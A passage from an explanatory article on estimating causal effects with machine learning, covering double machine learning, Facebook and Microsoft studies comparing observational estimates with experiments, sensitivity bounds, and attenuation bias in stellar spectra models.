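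If the platform had recorded shopper type, an analyst could compare heavy shoppers with heavy shoppers (11 percent against 10) and other users with other users (3 percent against 2), and would find the correct effect of 1 point in both groups. In practice, a platform is more likely to have features that only partly reveal shopping habits. Suppose that among users with the same features, the share of heavy shoppers is still 10 points higher for those who saw the ad. The estimate is then 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8 points. The features have removed three-quarters of the bias, but the estimate is still 80 percent too high.

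Economists call the regression with Z "long" and the one without it "short". *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the bias formula from linear regression to flexible machine-learned models, which lets analysts bound the bias by assuming a maximum strength for the omitted variables. The bias still depends on how strongly Z is related to the treatment and to the outcome, and on whether the variation Z explains in one is correlated with the variation it explains in the other. In one of the paper's examples, the treatment is the square of Z, so people with very high and very low Z receive the same treatment, the effects of Z on their outcomes cancel, and omitting Z causes no bias. The paper also shows that recorded features that explain the outcome reduce the possible bias, because they leave less outcome variation for an omitted variable to explain, while features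 that explain the treatment can increase it, because the estimate then relies on the little treatment variation that remains.

### Double machine learning

With thousands of features, no two users are exactly alike, so an analyst needs a model to make the comparison. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, devised a widely used method for this. In its simplest form, with X standing for the recorded features, it works as follows:

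1. Split the users at random into several groups, called folds, and set one fold aside.
2. On the remaining folds, train one model to predict from X whether a user buys, and a second model to predict from X whether the user sees the ad.
3. Apply both models to the fold set aside. For each user there, subtract the predicted purchase rate from the actual purchase (1 or 0), and the predicted chance of exposure from the actual exposure (1 or 0). The differences are called residuals.
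4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
5. Regress the purchase residuals on the exposure residuals. The slope is the estimated effect of the ad.

In the shopper example, suppose half of all users see the ad and the platform has recorded shopper type. A heavy shopper then has a 70 percent chance of seeing the ad and a 10.7 percent chance of buying. Heavy shoppers who see the ad have an exposure residual of 0.3 and buy at 11 percent, 0.3 percentage points more than predicted. Those who do not see it have a residual of −0.7 and buy at a rate 0.7 points lower than predicted. Both groups lie on a line with a slope of 1 point, as do the other users, so the method recovers the true effect.

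The second prediction model protects against regularisation bias. Flexible learners usually regularise their predictions, pulling them towards the average to keep them stable. Suppose a single model underestimated the difference between heavy shoppers and others by a quarter, at 6 points instead of 8. If an analyst subtracted its predictions from actual purchases and then compared users who saw the ad with those who didn't, the estimated effect would be 1.8 points, because part of the missing difference would be attributed to the ad. With double machine learning, the estimate is 1.24 points if both models understate the differences between shopper types by a quarter. If the understatement is only a tenth, double machine learning gives 1.04 points and the single model gives 1.32. The error in double machine learning depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it falls quickly as they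 improve.

The separate folds protect against overfitting, which the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes as fitting the noise peculiar to the training observations along with the signal. If the same users are then used to estimate the effect, the model's errors are correlated with their outcomes, which biases the estimate. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this bias can be in a simulation with 1,000 observations and a true effect of zero. The simulation used 200 candidate instruments, which are variables that may shift the treatment but affect the outcome only through it. Boosted trees without separate folds gave an average estimate of 0.37, and none of the 95 percent intervals from 1,000 runs contained zero. With separate folds, the average was −0.02 and 96 percent of the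 intervals contained zero.

Neither protection supplies any information about Z. If the example includes no data on shopper type or any other feature, the best prediction for everyone is a 50 percent chance of seeing the ad and a 6.5 percent chance of buying. Users who saw the ad then have an exposure residual of 0.5 and buy 2.1 points more than predicted, while the others have a residual of −0.5 and buy 2.1 points less. The slope is 4.2, the same as the raw gap. Ahrens and colleagues call the method "not a panacea" because the researcher still has to establish that the recorded variables identify the effect.

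The choice of learner also affects the estimate, even with a large sample. Ahrens and colleagues applied the method to 258,352 jobs posted on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate how the offered pay relates to how quickly someone takes the job. The slopes from twelve learners ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Three versions of boosted trees predicted both pay and waiting time far better than the other nine learners, and all three gave slopes between −0.04 and −0.06. Accuracy on held-out data helped the researchers identify the poor learners, but it can't reveal a missing confounder in the same way.

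### The 663 experiments

Gordon and colleagues tested how well such methods work on real advertising data by comparing them with experiments, as economists had earlier done with a job-training programme. Advertisers can have Facebook randomly divide their target audience into a test group, which is eligible to see the ad, and a control group, which is not. The ad still enters auctions for users in the control group, but if it wins, Facebook shows them the runner-up, which is what they would have seen had the campaign not existed.

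Not everyone in the test group sees the ad, and the median share who did was 77 percent. Dividing the difference in outcomes between the test and control groups by the share exposed gives the average effect on the people who saw the ad. If the test group's purchase rate were 0.77 percentage points higher than the control group's and 77 percent of the test group saw the ad, the effect on those who saw it would be 1 percentage point.

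The researchers randomly selected large American experiments that started between November 2019 and March 2020, each with at least a million users in the test group. They counted each pair of test and control groups as a separate experiment, which gave 663 experiments and about 7.9 billion user-experiment observations. Many experiments measured several outcomes, giving 1,673 combinations of experiment and outcome. Moakler worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the other two researchers became part-time employees to gain access to the data.

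They then discarded the control groups. This left the data that an advertiser would have after an ordinary campaign: a set of eligible users, some of whom had seen the ad. For each user they had more than 5,000 features, which came in four groups:

- descriptive features, such as age, number of friends, and recent clicks on ads
- interests, such as cooking or particular sports
- Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to take the desired action after seeing the ad
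- up to a month of the user's earlier actions on the advertiser's site

The third group is especially valuable, because the auction itself uses these estimates to choose a winner. Few advertisers could obtain data this detailed.

The researchers trained deep neural networks to predict exposure and outcomes. They used a version of double machine learning that allows the ad's effect to vary between users but still requires unconfoundedness. They also used propensity score matching, an older method that needs only the exposure model. They sorted users into 100 bands by their predicted chance of seeing the ad, compared exposed and unexposed users within each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more exposed users.

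They reported the results as lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action among people who saw it, compared with their rate had they not seen it. In the shopper example, the true lift is 1/7.6, or 13 percent, while the raw comparison gives 4.2/4.4, or 95 percent. The actions belong to different stages of the purchase funnel. Viewing a product page is in the upper funnel, adding a product to a shopping cart is in the middle, and buying it is in the lower funnel.

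| | Upper funnel | Middle funnel | Lower funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lift, experiments | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Median lift, double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Median lift, propensity matching | 173% | 176% | 64% |
| Median absolute error, double machine learning | 115 points | 103 points | 57 points |
| Median absolute error, propensity matching | 128 points | 152 points | 56 points |

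The errors on individual campaigns were larger than the gaps between the medians, partly because some estimates were too low and others far too high. In about three-quarters of cases, the double machine learning estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain.

The features were still useful. Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users in about four out of five cases, and did worse in the rest. It at least halved the error in more than half of cases, while matching did so in about 40 percent. But the raw comparisons were so biased that removing half of the error, or even three-quarters as in the shopper example, left a poor estimate.

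### A data problem or a model problem

Gordon and colleagues believe that the remaining selection bias is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'", because Facebook had not kept the records that would explain who saw each ad. Selection happens again at every auction, so an analyst would need the information that determined whether the ad entered that auction, won it, and appeared on the user's screen, including the state of the competition and Facebook's predictions about the user at that moment. The researchers had descriptive features from the Sunday before each campaign and the estimated chance that the user would act, taken from the first auction in which the user was considered, but Facebook's delivery system kept updating its predictions after that.

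Storing all the data would be expensive. The researchers estimate that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points spread over many servers and engineering teams. Companies may also limit how long they store detailed data on individuals. An advertiser can measure a campaign's effect for much less by running an experiment.

The evidence for a data problem is fairly good but indirect. Two different methods tended to overestimate the effects, as expected if users who saw the ads were keener to buy in ways the features did not capture. Gordon and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system that recorded each auction and used its data to reproduce the result of an experiment. This shows that auction records can be enough to recover an experimental result, but because Tunuguntla used a new method on a different system, it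 does not show that such records would have corrected these 663 estimates.

The models probably contributed to the error as well. To save computing time, the researchers tuned the networks on a random subset of the 1,673 cases and used the same settings for all of them, and double machine learning can be sensitive to such choices. Errors also tended to be smaller in experiments with more users, which suggests that some of the error came from estimation. A clean test would be to run the same models with and without auction records, but Facebook did not keep those records for these campaigns.

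Both methods did better in some kinds of campaign, often for reasons that fit the omitted-variable formula. Errors were smaller when few people would have taken the action without the ad. If almost nobody buys without an ad, heavy shoppers and other users can hardly differ in how much they buy without it, so the effect of Z on Y is small. Errors were also smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. The researchers suspect that targeting past customers adds selection that is hard to correct. Both methods also did better when a smaller share of the test group was exposed, which leaves more unexposed users for comparison. Average errors remained high even under the best conditions.

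### Predicting effects from past experiments

Running an experiment for every campaign would avoid these problems, but advertisers dislike withholding ads from potential customers. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) proposes training a model on past experiments instead of correcting for selection among users. Each experiment is one training example. The inputs describe the campaign as a whole, and the outcome is the effect that the experiment measured. The model then predicts the effects of campaigns that had no control group.

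The training data had 2,226 examples from a larger set of Meta experiments that includes the earlier 663. Each combination of experiment and outcome again counts as a separate example. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted the number of extra conversions (actions the advertiser counts, such as purchases) per dollar spent.

Some inputs were settings the advertiser chose before the campaign, such as the budget and target audience. Others became available only afterwards, such as the share of eligible users who saw the ad, the average outcome among all eligible users, and the number of last-click conversions. Last-click attribution, a common industry practice, credits a conversion to the last ad the person clicked within a set period, often seven days.

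| Prediction of extra conversions per dollar | R² on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Model with campaign settings only | 0.35 |
| Model with settings and average outcome | 0.46 |
| Model with settings, average outcome and seven-day last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| Model with all inputs | 0.88 |

Last-click conversions were thus a poor measure of an ad's effect but a very good input for predicting it. They overstated the effect by a factor of 1.33 on average, with a factor of 1.2 for online retailers and 2.0 for travel companies. About half of the travel conversions credited to ads would therefore have happened anyway. A model trained on experiments can learn such corrections, for example that a travel campaign with 1,000 last-click conversions might have caused about 500. Part of the improvement from 0.19 to 0.88 comes from this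 rescaling, which a much simpler model could also do.

Adjusting for clicks would be a mistake in an ordinary comparison of users. People can click on an ad only after seeing it, and those who click are often the ones who were already most interested in the product. Comparing users within groups of clickers and non-clickers would therefore remove part of the ad's effect and introduce new selection. The campaign-level model can use clicks safely because random assignment in each experiment has already separated the ad's effect from customers' prior interest. The model only has to predict the effect each experiment measured, and any input correlated with that effect can help, as variable C did in the blood-pressure simulation. Even an unrecorded trait that makes people more likely both to see ads and to buy can improve the predictions if it affects the campaign's totals.

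Gordon and colleagues state three assumptions about new campaigns. First, a campaign without a control group must produce the same totals as it would have in the test group of an experiment. This is plausible because users do not know about the experiment and Facebook delivers the ads in the same way. Second, the past experiments must be representative of the campaigns whose effects the model will predict. Third, the relationship between the inputs and the effect must stay the same.

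The researchers tested how accuracy falls when new campaigns are less like those in the training data. R² was 0.87 for new campaigns by advertisers already in the training data and 0.72 for campaigns by other advertisers. They also trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, with one model using campaigns from the same segment as the test campaigns and the other using campaigns from outside it. A model trained on 2019 campaigns had an R² of 0.60 for campaigns in 2020, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on other 2020 campaigns. For travel companies, R² was 0.56 without travel campaigns in the training data and 0.81 with them. A platform that used this method would have to keep running experiments in every part of its business.

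All these tests used campaigns whose advertisers had chosen to run an experiment. Advertisers who never do so may differ in ways that affect the results, and no test on existing experiments can rule this out. The researchers suggest that platforms address this problem directly by running small background experiments on campaigns the platforms select.

Adding experiments to the training data raised R² from 0.37 with 50 experiments to 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. Each additional experiment provides another measured effect, which more users in ordinary campaigns do not.

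Advertisers often just need to know whether a campaign was worth its cost. Gordon and colleagues calculated how often the model and the experiment would give different answers, using a range of thresholds for success. The two disagreed for 8 to 12 percent of campaigns. Last-click attribution disagreed with the experiment for 12 to 20 percent, and too often made unsuccessful campaigns look successful. Amazon now uses a version of the method in its system for dividing credit for a purchase among the ads a customer saw, described in *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025). Meta independently developed a similar approach.

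## A Windows feature released in two ways: one effect recovered, another missed

The 663 advertising experiments left some doubt about how much of the error came from missing data and how much from the models. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, offer a sharper comparison. They used the same Windows devices, recorded inputs and methods to estimate one software feature's effect on two outcomes, and got one effect right and the other wrong.

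### One feature, two rollouts

For some months before December 2022, Windows users had been able to turn on a new feature in their settings, but few had done so. Microsoft then ran an experiment on about 435,000 devices whose users had not turned it on. For two weeks, it switched the feature on for a random 2.6 percent of them, while the rest could not use it. Young and Dillon, both of Microsoft, paired the experiment with data on about 445,000 devices from the same two weeks. On 4.5 percent of these, the user had opted in. An analyst with only the opt-in data would have to estimate the feature's effect by comparing adopters with everyone else, and the experiment shows what that estimate should have been.

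The recorded inputs were how long each device was in use, the time spent in various browsers, past engagement, region, the type of user (such as gamer or developer), the manufacturer and three technical specifications. The researchers disguised the feature, the outcomes and some of the inputs so they could publish the data. The targeted outcome is a yes-or-no measure of device performance that the feature was meant to change. The general outcome is another performance measure, averaging about 4 units, that the feature changed as a side effect.

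Adopters used their computers more than other users did. Their devices were in use for an average of 54 hours over the two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others, and 69 percent of them were in the "highly engaged" category, compared with 45 percent. People who use a computer more have more chances both to come across a new feature and to run into performance problems.

### Overlap and trimming

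Like the methods in the Facebook study, those used here require unconfoundedness and overlap. In symbols, overlap means that at every combination of recorded inputs x,

0 < P(D = 1 | x) < 1

where D is 1 for devices with the feature and 0 for the rest. If devices of some type never have the feature, the data contain no examples of its effect on them, and a model can only extrapolate from other types.

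Chances of opting in that are close to 0 also cause trouble. The researchers' preferred method, a close relative of double machine learning, predicts each device's outcome with and without the feature and averages the difference. It then corrects this average using the prediction errors, dividing each adopter's error by that device's estimated chance of opting in. The error of an adopter with a 5 percent chance counts 20 times, because the device stands in for itself and 19 similar devices that did not opt in. With a 0.5 percent chance, it would count 200 times, so a few unusual devices could determine the result. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because, under unconfoundedness, only the outcome predictions or the estimated chances need to be correct, not both.

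The usual remedy for poor overlap is trimming, or dropping the cases whose estimated chance is too close to 0 or 1. Young and Dillon used a rule for choosing the cut-offs that give the most precise estimate, and kept devices whose estimated chance of opting in was between 2.6 and 97.4 percent. This removed 32 percent of the devices in the opt-in data (33 percent of the non-adopters but only 8 percent of the adopters). The trimmed estimate describes only devices with a reasonable chance of opting in, so the researchers applied the same cut-offs to the experiment to keep the comparison fair.

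### The general outcome

The table gives the feature's estimated effect on the general outcome, in the units of that outcome.

| | Opt-in data | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference, all devices | 1.21 | 0.43 |
| Raw difference, after trimming | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Doubly robust estimate, all devices | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Doubly robust estimate, after trimming | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Trimming alone removed more than half of the raw difference in the opt-in data, and adjusting for the recorded inputs brought the estimate down to the experimental result. After trimming, four other methods, including ordinary linear regression, also gave 95 percent intervals that contained the experimental result. The experimental result is imprecise, with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.36, so the near-perfect match is partly luck, but the raw difference of 0.55 is clearly too high.

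In the experimental column, adjustment halved the raw difference, from 0.43 to 0.21, although random assignment should make adjustment almost unnecessary. Among devices where Microsoft switched the feature on, 49.5 percent were highly engaged, compared with 44.9 percent of the others. Young and Dillon consider the groups balanced by a common rule of thumb, but with more than 11,000 devices in the smaller group, this gap is about ten times its standard error and very unlikely to be chance. The benchmark therefore also relies to some extent on the recorded inputs, so its match with the opt-in estimate is a weaker test than it first appears. Still, the opt-in estimate is within sampling error even of the experiment's raw difference after trimming.

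### Poor tuning

The researchers tuned the models behind these results by searching for the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree) that predicted best on held-out data. They also averaged 50 runs of each model because different random splits of the data gave slightly different estimates, although this variation was smaller than the sampling error.

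They then repeated the analysis with other learners and settings. They used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well each model predicted opting in. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen adopter higher than a randomly chosen non-adopter, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Learner | R² for the general outcome, devices without the feature | AUC for opting in |
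|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, tuned | 0.130 | 0.597 |
| Linear and logistic regression | 0.095 | 0.578 |
| Neural network, tuned | 0.078 | 0.567 |
| Random forest, default settings | 0.064 | 0.537 |
| Neural network, barely tuned | 0.031 | 0.498 |

The better a learner's predictions, the closer its estimate of the effect tended to be to the experimental result. The worst learners did no better than the raw comparison. A network with an AUC of 0.498 cannot tell likely adopters from unlikely ones, so adjusting for its predictions changes almost nothing, even though the data include hours of use. The random forest with default settings failed because some of its estimated chances of adoption were so extreme that a few devices received enormous weights. It put the effect at −55 on an outcome that averages about 4.

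Plain regression predicted better than even the tuned neural network, so flexibility alone was no advantage. Boosted trees did almost as well with default settings as with tuned ones, which Young and Dillon attribute to coincidence. As with the Amazon job postings, accuracy on held-out data revealed the poor learners, which an analyst can retune or replace without collecting new data.

### The targeted outcome

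For the targeted outcome, careful tuning did not help. In the opt-in data, 98.6 percent of devices without the feature had this outcome, compared with 45.4 percent of adopters' devices. In the experiment, the rates were 98.6 and 60.1 percent. After trimming and adjustment, the estimated fall was 43 percent in the experiment and 54 percent in the opt-in data. Trimming probably raised the experimental figure because it removed many lightly used devices, on which the feature had less effect. The estimates from all five methods were far from the experimental result and almost the same as the raw difference.

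Young and Dillon suspect that at least one unrecorded variable affects both who opts in and the outcome the feature targets. The recorded variables are a standard set that Microsoft's product team uses in many analyses. Such a set could easily include the main influences on a general performance measure but miss those specific to the measure this feature was designed to change.

They also point out that the inputs barely predicted the targeted outcome. Among adopters' devices, the model's AUC for this outcome was 0.54. It was 0.82 among devices without the feature, but nearly all of those had the same outcome, so accuracy there is hard to judge. The low AUC among adopters suggests that a variable is missing but doesn't prove it, because the outcome may simply depend on chance. The inputs also left 87 percent of the variation in the general outcome unexplained, and the estimate for that outcome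 was still right. But with an AUC of 0.54, an unrecorded variable could account for much of the variation in the targeted outcome among adopters.

The rates are also a clue to what kind of variable is missing. If the feature had lowered the rate by 43 percentage points on adopters' devices, about 88 percent of those devices would have had the outcome without it. The remaining 12 percent would be eight times the share of other devices that did not have the outcome. A hidden trait could be that strongly related to ordinary performance, but it seems more likely that the feature has a larger effect on devices whose users chose it. These users may rely on it more, and some may have had it on for months, whereas devices in the experiment had it for only two weeks. If so, the estimate of 54 percent could be roughly right for adopters but wrong as a forecast for a general release. The experiment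 can't settle this, because it excluded devices whose users had already opted in. In either case, the recorded inputs do not include the relevant variable.

The biased estimates still ranked groups of devices correctly. The researchers grouped devices by manufacturer, total use and one technical specification. In the experiment, the average fall ranged from 23 points in the least affected group to 46 in the most affected. In the opt-in data, the range was 41 to 56, with the groups in the same order. A company could use such estimates to decide which devices should get a feature first, but it would get the size of the effect wrong.

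### A bound on the bias

Without an experiment, an analyst can still ask how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Chernozhukov and colleagues, in *Long Story Short*, provide the formula that Young and Dillon used. Let θ be the effect that an analyst would find with the omitted variable Z in the data, and θₛ the effect found without it. Then

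|θₛ − θ| ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

The four terms are:

- **C_Y** describes how much Z would improve predictions of the outcome. Its square is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome, after accounting for the treatment and the recorded inputs, that Z would explain.
- **C_D** describes how much Z would improve predictions of who gets the treatment. For a yes-or-no treatment, its square is the proportional increase in average precision from adding Z, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the treatment given the inputs.
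- **ρ** is a correlation between −1 and 1. It measures whether the errors that omitting Z causes on the outcome side line up with those it causes on the treatment side. If they are unrelated, there is no bias.
- **S** sets the scale. It is the square root of the average squared error of the outcome predictions times the average precision of the treatment predictions, both without Z. It is the only term that the analyst can calculate from the data.

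The right-hand side equals the size of the bias when ρ, C_Y and C_D take their true values. Since nobody knows these values, the analyst enters the largest values that seem plausible, which gives a bound.

In the invented advertising example, the true effect of the ad was 1 percentage point, but the raw difference was 4.2 points because the platform had not recorded shopper type. Suppose again that half of all users saw the ad. Shopper type explains only 2.2 percent of the remaining variation in purchases, so C_Y is 0.149. The variance of exposure is 0.25 without shopper type and 0.21 with it, so precision rises by 19 percent, from 4 to 4.76, and C_D is 0.436. S is 0.491 and ρ is 1. The product is 0.032, or 3.2 points, which is the difference between 4.2 and 1. When the true effect is small, even a variable that explains about 2 percent of the remaining variation in the outcome can make the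 estimate about four times the true effect.

### Robustness values

The robustness value summarizes this analysis in one number. Suppose the omitted variable explains the same share R of the variation that the recorded data leave unexplained in the outcome and in the treatment, so that C_Y² is R and C_D² is R/(1 − R). The robustness value is the smallest R at which the bias could account for the entire estimate. For the raw difference of 4.2 points in the advertising example, with ρ at 1, the robustness value is about 8 percent.

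Young and Dillon calculated robustness values for both outcomes. For the general outcome, with ρ at 0.5, the value was 1.31 percent, and a confounder half as strong would have extended the confidence interval to zero. For the targeted outcome, the value was 74.8 percent. Someone without the experiment would therefore have doubted the estimate for the general outcome, which was correct, and trusted the estimate for the targeted outcome, which was off by a quarter.

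Both robustness values correctly indicate whether the effect could be zero. At a given ρ, the robustness value depends only on the size of the estimate relative to S. The estimated effect on the general outcome is about 0.2 units, against a standard deviation of 6.7 units, so a weak confounder could produce an estimate of this size on its own. The estimated effect on the targeted outcome is a fall of more than 50 percentage points, while the standard deviation among devices without the feature is only 12 points. Hardly any confounder could produce such a large estimate if the true effect were zero, and the experiment confirms that the feature does cause a large fall. But the calculation does not measure whether a confounder exists, and it considers only how strong one must be to cause an error of 100 percent of the estimate.

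By the same formula, a weaker confounder, with an R of about 25 percent instead of 75, is enough to bring the estimate from 54 down to 43 percent. Suppose a release were worth its cost only if it lowered the outcome by at least 50 percent. The estimate of 54 percent would justify the release even though the true figure falls below the threshold, and a confounder with an R of about 10 percent would be enough to reverse the decision. The definition in *Long Story Short* allows any such threshold in place of zero, and Young and Dillon recommend using the cost of treatment when the size of the effect matters.

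The analyst still has to judge how strong a hypothetical confounder could plausibly be, often by comparing it with recorded inputs. Total use was the strongest recorded input for the general outcome. An unrecorded variable as strong as total use would change the estimate for the targeted outcome by only about 1 percentage point, but the actual error was about 11 points. The comparison failed because the missing variable mattered more than the recorded ones, which can happen when data were collected for another purpose.

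The robustness value also depends on the assumed ρ. Young and Dillon chose 0.5 because it was well above the values for their influential recorded inputs. Analysts usually set ρ to 1 when they have no further information, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial based on a simulated case from Booking.com. Doing so here would roughly halve the robustness value for the general outcome.

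Knowledge of the subject can sometimes provide a better benchmark. Chernozhukov and colleagues studied whether eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan offered by employers, increases people's financial assets. After adjustment for income, age and other recorded variables, eligible people had about $9,000 more. But firms might differ in unrecorded ways, such as how much they add to match their employees' savings. From the usual size of these contributions, the researchers calculated that such differences might explain about 4 percent of the remaining variation in assets. They assumed that the differences might also explain about 3 percent of the remaining variation in eligibility. The resulting bias could be as large as $4,200, which would roughly halve the estimate. This limit depends on both assumptions, but readers who dispute them can work out in dollars how much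 other values would change the result.

### Checking an effect that must be zero

A placebo test can sometimes reveal confounding that a robustness value cannot. The analyst applies the same method to an outcome the treatment could not have affected, such as one measured before the treatment began. If the method still finds an effect, the groups differ in some way the adjustment did not account for.

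*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) applies this test to a famous dataset. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde took a randomised trial of a job-training programme for people with very poor employment prospects and replaced its control group with people from two national surveys. Most methods of the time failed to reproduce the trial's results. The men in the two surveys had earned an average of about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, while the 185 trainees in the version of the data that Imbens and Xu mainly used had earned about $1,500. A raw comparison made training appear to reduce later earnings by $8,497 or $15,204, depending on the survey.

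After Imbens and Xu trimmed the data to improve overlap, modern methods gave mostly similar estimates. With the first survey as the comparison group, the estimates clustered around the experimental result of $1,911. With the second, they were all negative, while the trial showed a gain of $306 for the trainees who remained, although the samples were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the gap. The researchers then estimated the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. Every method found a large negative effect with both surveys. The good result with the first survey therefore seems partly due to luck, and the agreement between methods showed only that they were all estimating the same adjusted difference.

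Young and Dillon reanalysed the same data with cut-offs that kept more of the trainees. Their estimates for the first survey also agreed with the trial. For the second survey, the experimental result rose from $306 to $1,775 because the sample contained different trainees. Three of their four methods gave about $1,000 and the fourth gave about −$1,300. When overlap is poor, the choice of cut-offs can change the true effect for the remaining sample as much as the choice of method changes the estimate.

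The Windows data contain no measurements of either outcome from before users opted in, so this kind of placebo test is not possible. The researchers instead compared devices that lacked the feature in the experiment with those that lacked it in the opt-in data, and found no detectable difference in either outcome. This supports using the experiment as a benchmark, but it provides no information about adopters, because the comparison did not include any. Records of the targeted outcome from a few months earlier would have been more useful, because they could have shown whether adopters' devices already performed differently, although not whether the feature would affect them more.

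### Controlling for a recorded confounder in a deep network

If the confounder is on record, adjustment can recover much of what its omission cost, but a deep network needs more than an extra input. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that predict high alcohol consumption from brain scans. Suppose the average outcome is the sum of a baseline, an effect f(X) of the scan and an effect h(Z) of a covariate such as age. They prove that a network trained on scans alone converges to the baseline plus

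f(X) + E(h(Z) | X)

The second term is the part of the age effect that the network can infer from the scan. It helps prediction as long as the relationship between age and drinking stays the same, and hurts it when that relationship changes.

To test this, the researchers resampled brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, so that younger people in the training data were much more likely to be heavy drinkers. In the test data, age and drinking were unrelated.

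| Training data and method | AUC on the test data |
|---|---|
| Age unrelated to drinking, scan only | 0.702 |
| Age related to drinking, scan only | 0.614 |
| Age related to drinking, age as an extra input | 0.612 |
| Age related to drinking, last layer refitted with age on the same data | 0.635 |
| Age related to drinking, last layer refitted with age on separate data | 0.686 |

Adding age as an input to the network did not help. The network can already estimate age from the scan, so nothing in the training forces it to attribute the effect of age to the age input. Pfeuffer and colleagues instead train a network on scans alone, then refit only its last layer with age as a separate term. They use different parts of the data for the two steps, as in double machine learning, and rotate the parts so that every scan contributes to both. To predict, they average over the ages in the training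 data, so a person's own age affects the result only through the scan. This recovered about four-fifths of the lost performance.

The conditions were favourable because the researchers had created the confounding themselves and had an accurate record of the confounder. They also ran simulations in which the recorded covariate contained random error. Controlling for that covariate removed only part of the bias, and larger training samples did not reduce the rest.

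## Stellar spectra: noisy inputs flatten what a neural network learns

Nearly every input to an astronomer's model contains random error, because a telescope collects only a limited amount of light from each star.

### From starlight to metallicity

A spectrum records a star's brightness at many wavelengths. Atoms in the star's outer layers absorb light at particular wavelengths, which leaves dark lines, and an element's lines generally deepen as its abundance rises. Astronomers divide each spectrum by its smooth background level, so that the flux (the brightness at one pixel of the spectrum) is about 1 between the lines and lower within them. Line depths help them estimate the star's metallicity, its content of elements heavier than helium. The metallicity scale is logarithmic, with the Sun at 0, so a star at −2 has a hundredth of the Sun's proportion of these elements.

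Theoretical models of spectra are often not accurate enough at low resolution, so astronomers train machine-learning models on stars that they have also observed at higher resolution. For example, they pair low-resolution spectra from the LAMOST survey with metallicities that the high-resolution APOGEE survey measured for the same stars. The trained model then estimates metallicity for stars that only LAMOST has observed.

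Neural networks that estimate stellar properties from spectra tend to predict high values too low and low values too high. They therefore overestimate the metallicity of very metal-poor stars, which help astronomers reconstruct the early history of the Milky Way. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, traces this compression to random error in the inputs. It appeared in simulations even when the labels were perfect and the training data were spread evenly, so that extreme values were not scarce.

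### The attenuation factor

Take a single pixel. Let Z be its true flux, measured from the average, and let the outcome be Y = βZ. The telescope records X = Z + U, where the error U averages zero and is unrelated to Z. With unlimited data, a straight-line fit of Y on X has the slope

slope = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

The error is unrelated to Y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which is β Var(Z). It does add to the variance of X, which is Var(Z) + Var(U). Dividing one by the other gives

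slope = β × 1 / (1 + Var(U)/Var(Z))

The fraction that multiplies β is the attenuation factor. On a plot, the error spreads the points sideways but not up or down, so the line fitted to them is flatter. The factor depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, here the standard deviation of Z divided by that of U. The middle column below assumes that the true flux has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Flux error | Attenuation factor |
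|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 3 | about 3% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 |

The number of stars does not appear in the formula, so a larger sample leaves the factor unchanged.

Noise flattens curved relationships more than straight ones. If Y depends on the nth power of Z, Ting's approximation multiplies the ratio of variances by n². At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the factor falls from 0.99 for a straight line to 0.96 for a square and 0.92 for a cube.

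Several pixels that respond to the same property reduce the flattening, because their independent errors partly cancel. If ten pixels have the same true flux and each has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the error in their average has a tenth of the variance of a single pixel's error, and the factor rises from 0.50 to 10/11, or 0.91. Pixels that carry unrelated information do not provide this benefit. Iron, with dozens of strong lines, is therefore less affected than potassium or vanadium, which have only two or three usable lines.

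### Errors that leave the slope alone

Random error in the outcome does not change the slope if it is unrelated to X, because it leaves Cov(X, Y) and Var(X) unchanged. It only increases the scatter around the line. More accurate metallicity labels would therefore not remove the flattening. The yes-or-no labels in the first section were different because an error in a true yes can only make it a no, so the error depends on the true label.

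The derivation also assumes classical error, in which the recorded value varies around the true one, as with an imprecise instrument. In Berkson error, the true value varies around the recorded one, so Z = X + U, with U unrelated to X. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon, a radioactive gas, in which researchers assigned the area's average exposure to people whose own exposure they had not measured. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of islands contaminated by a nuclear accident, where researchers assign each inhabitant the island's average dose.

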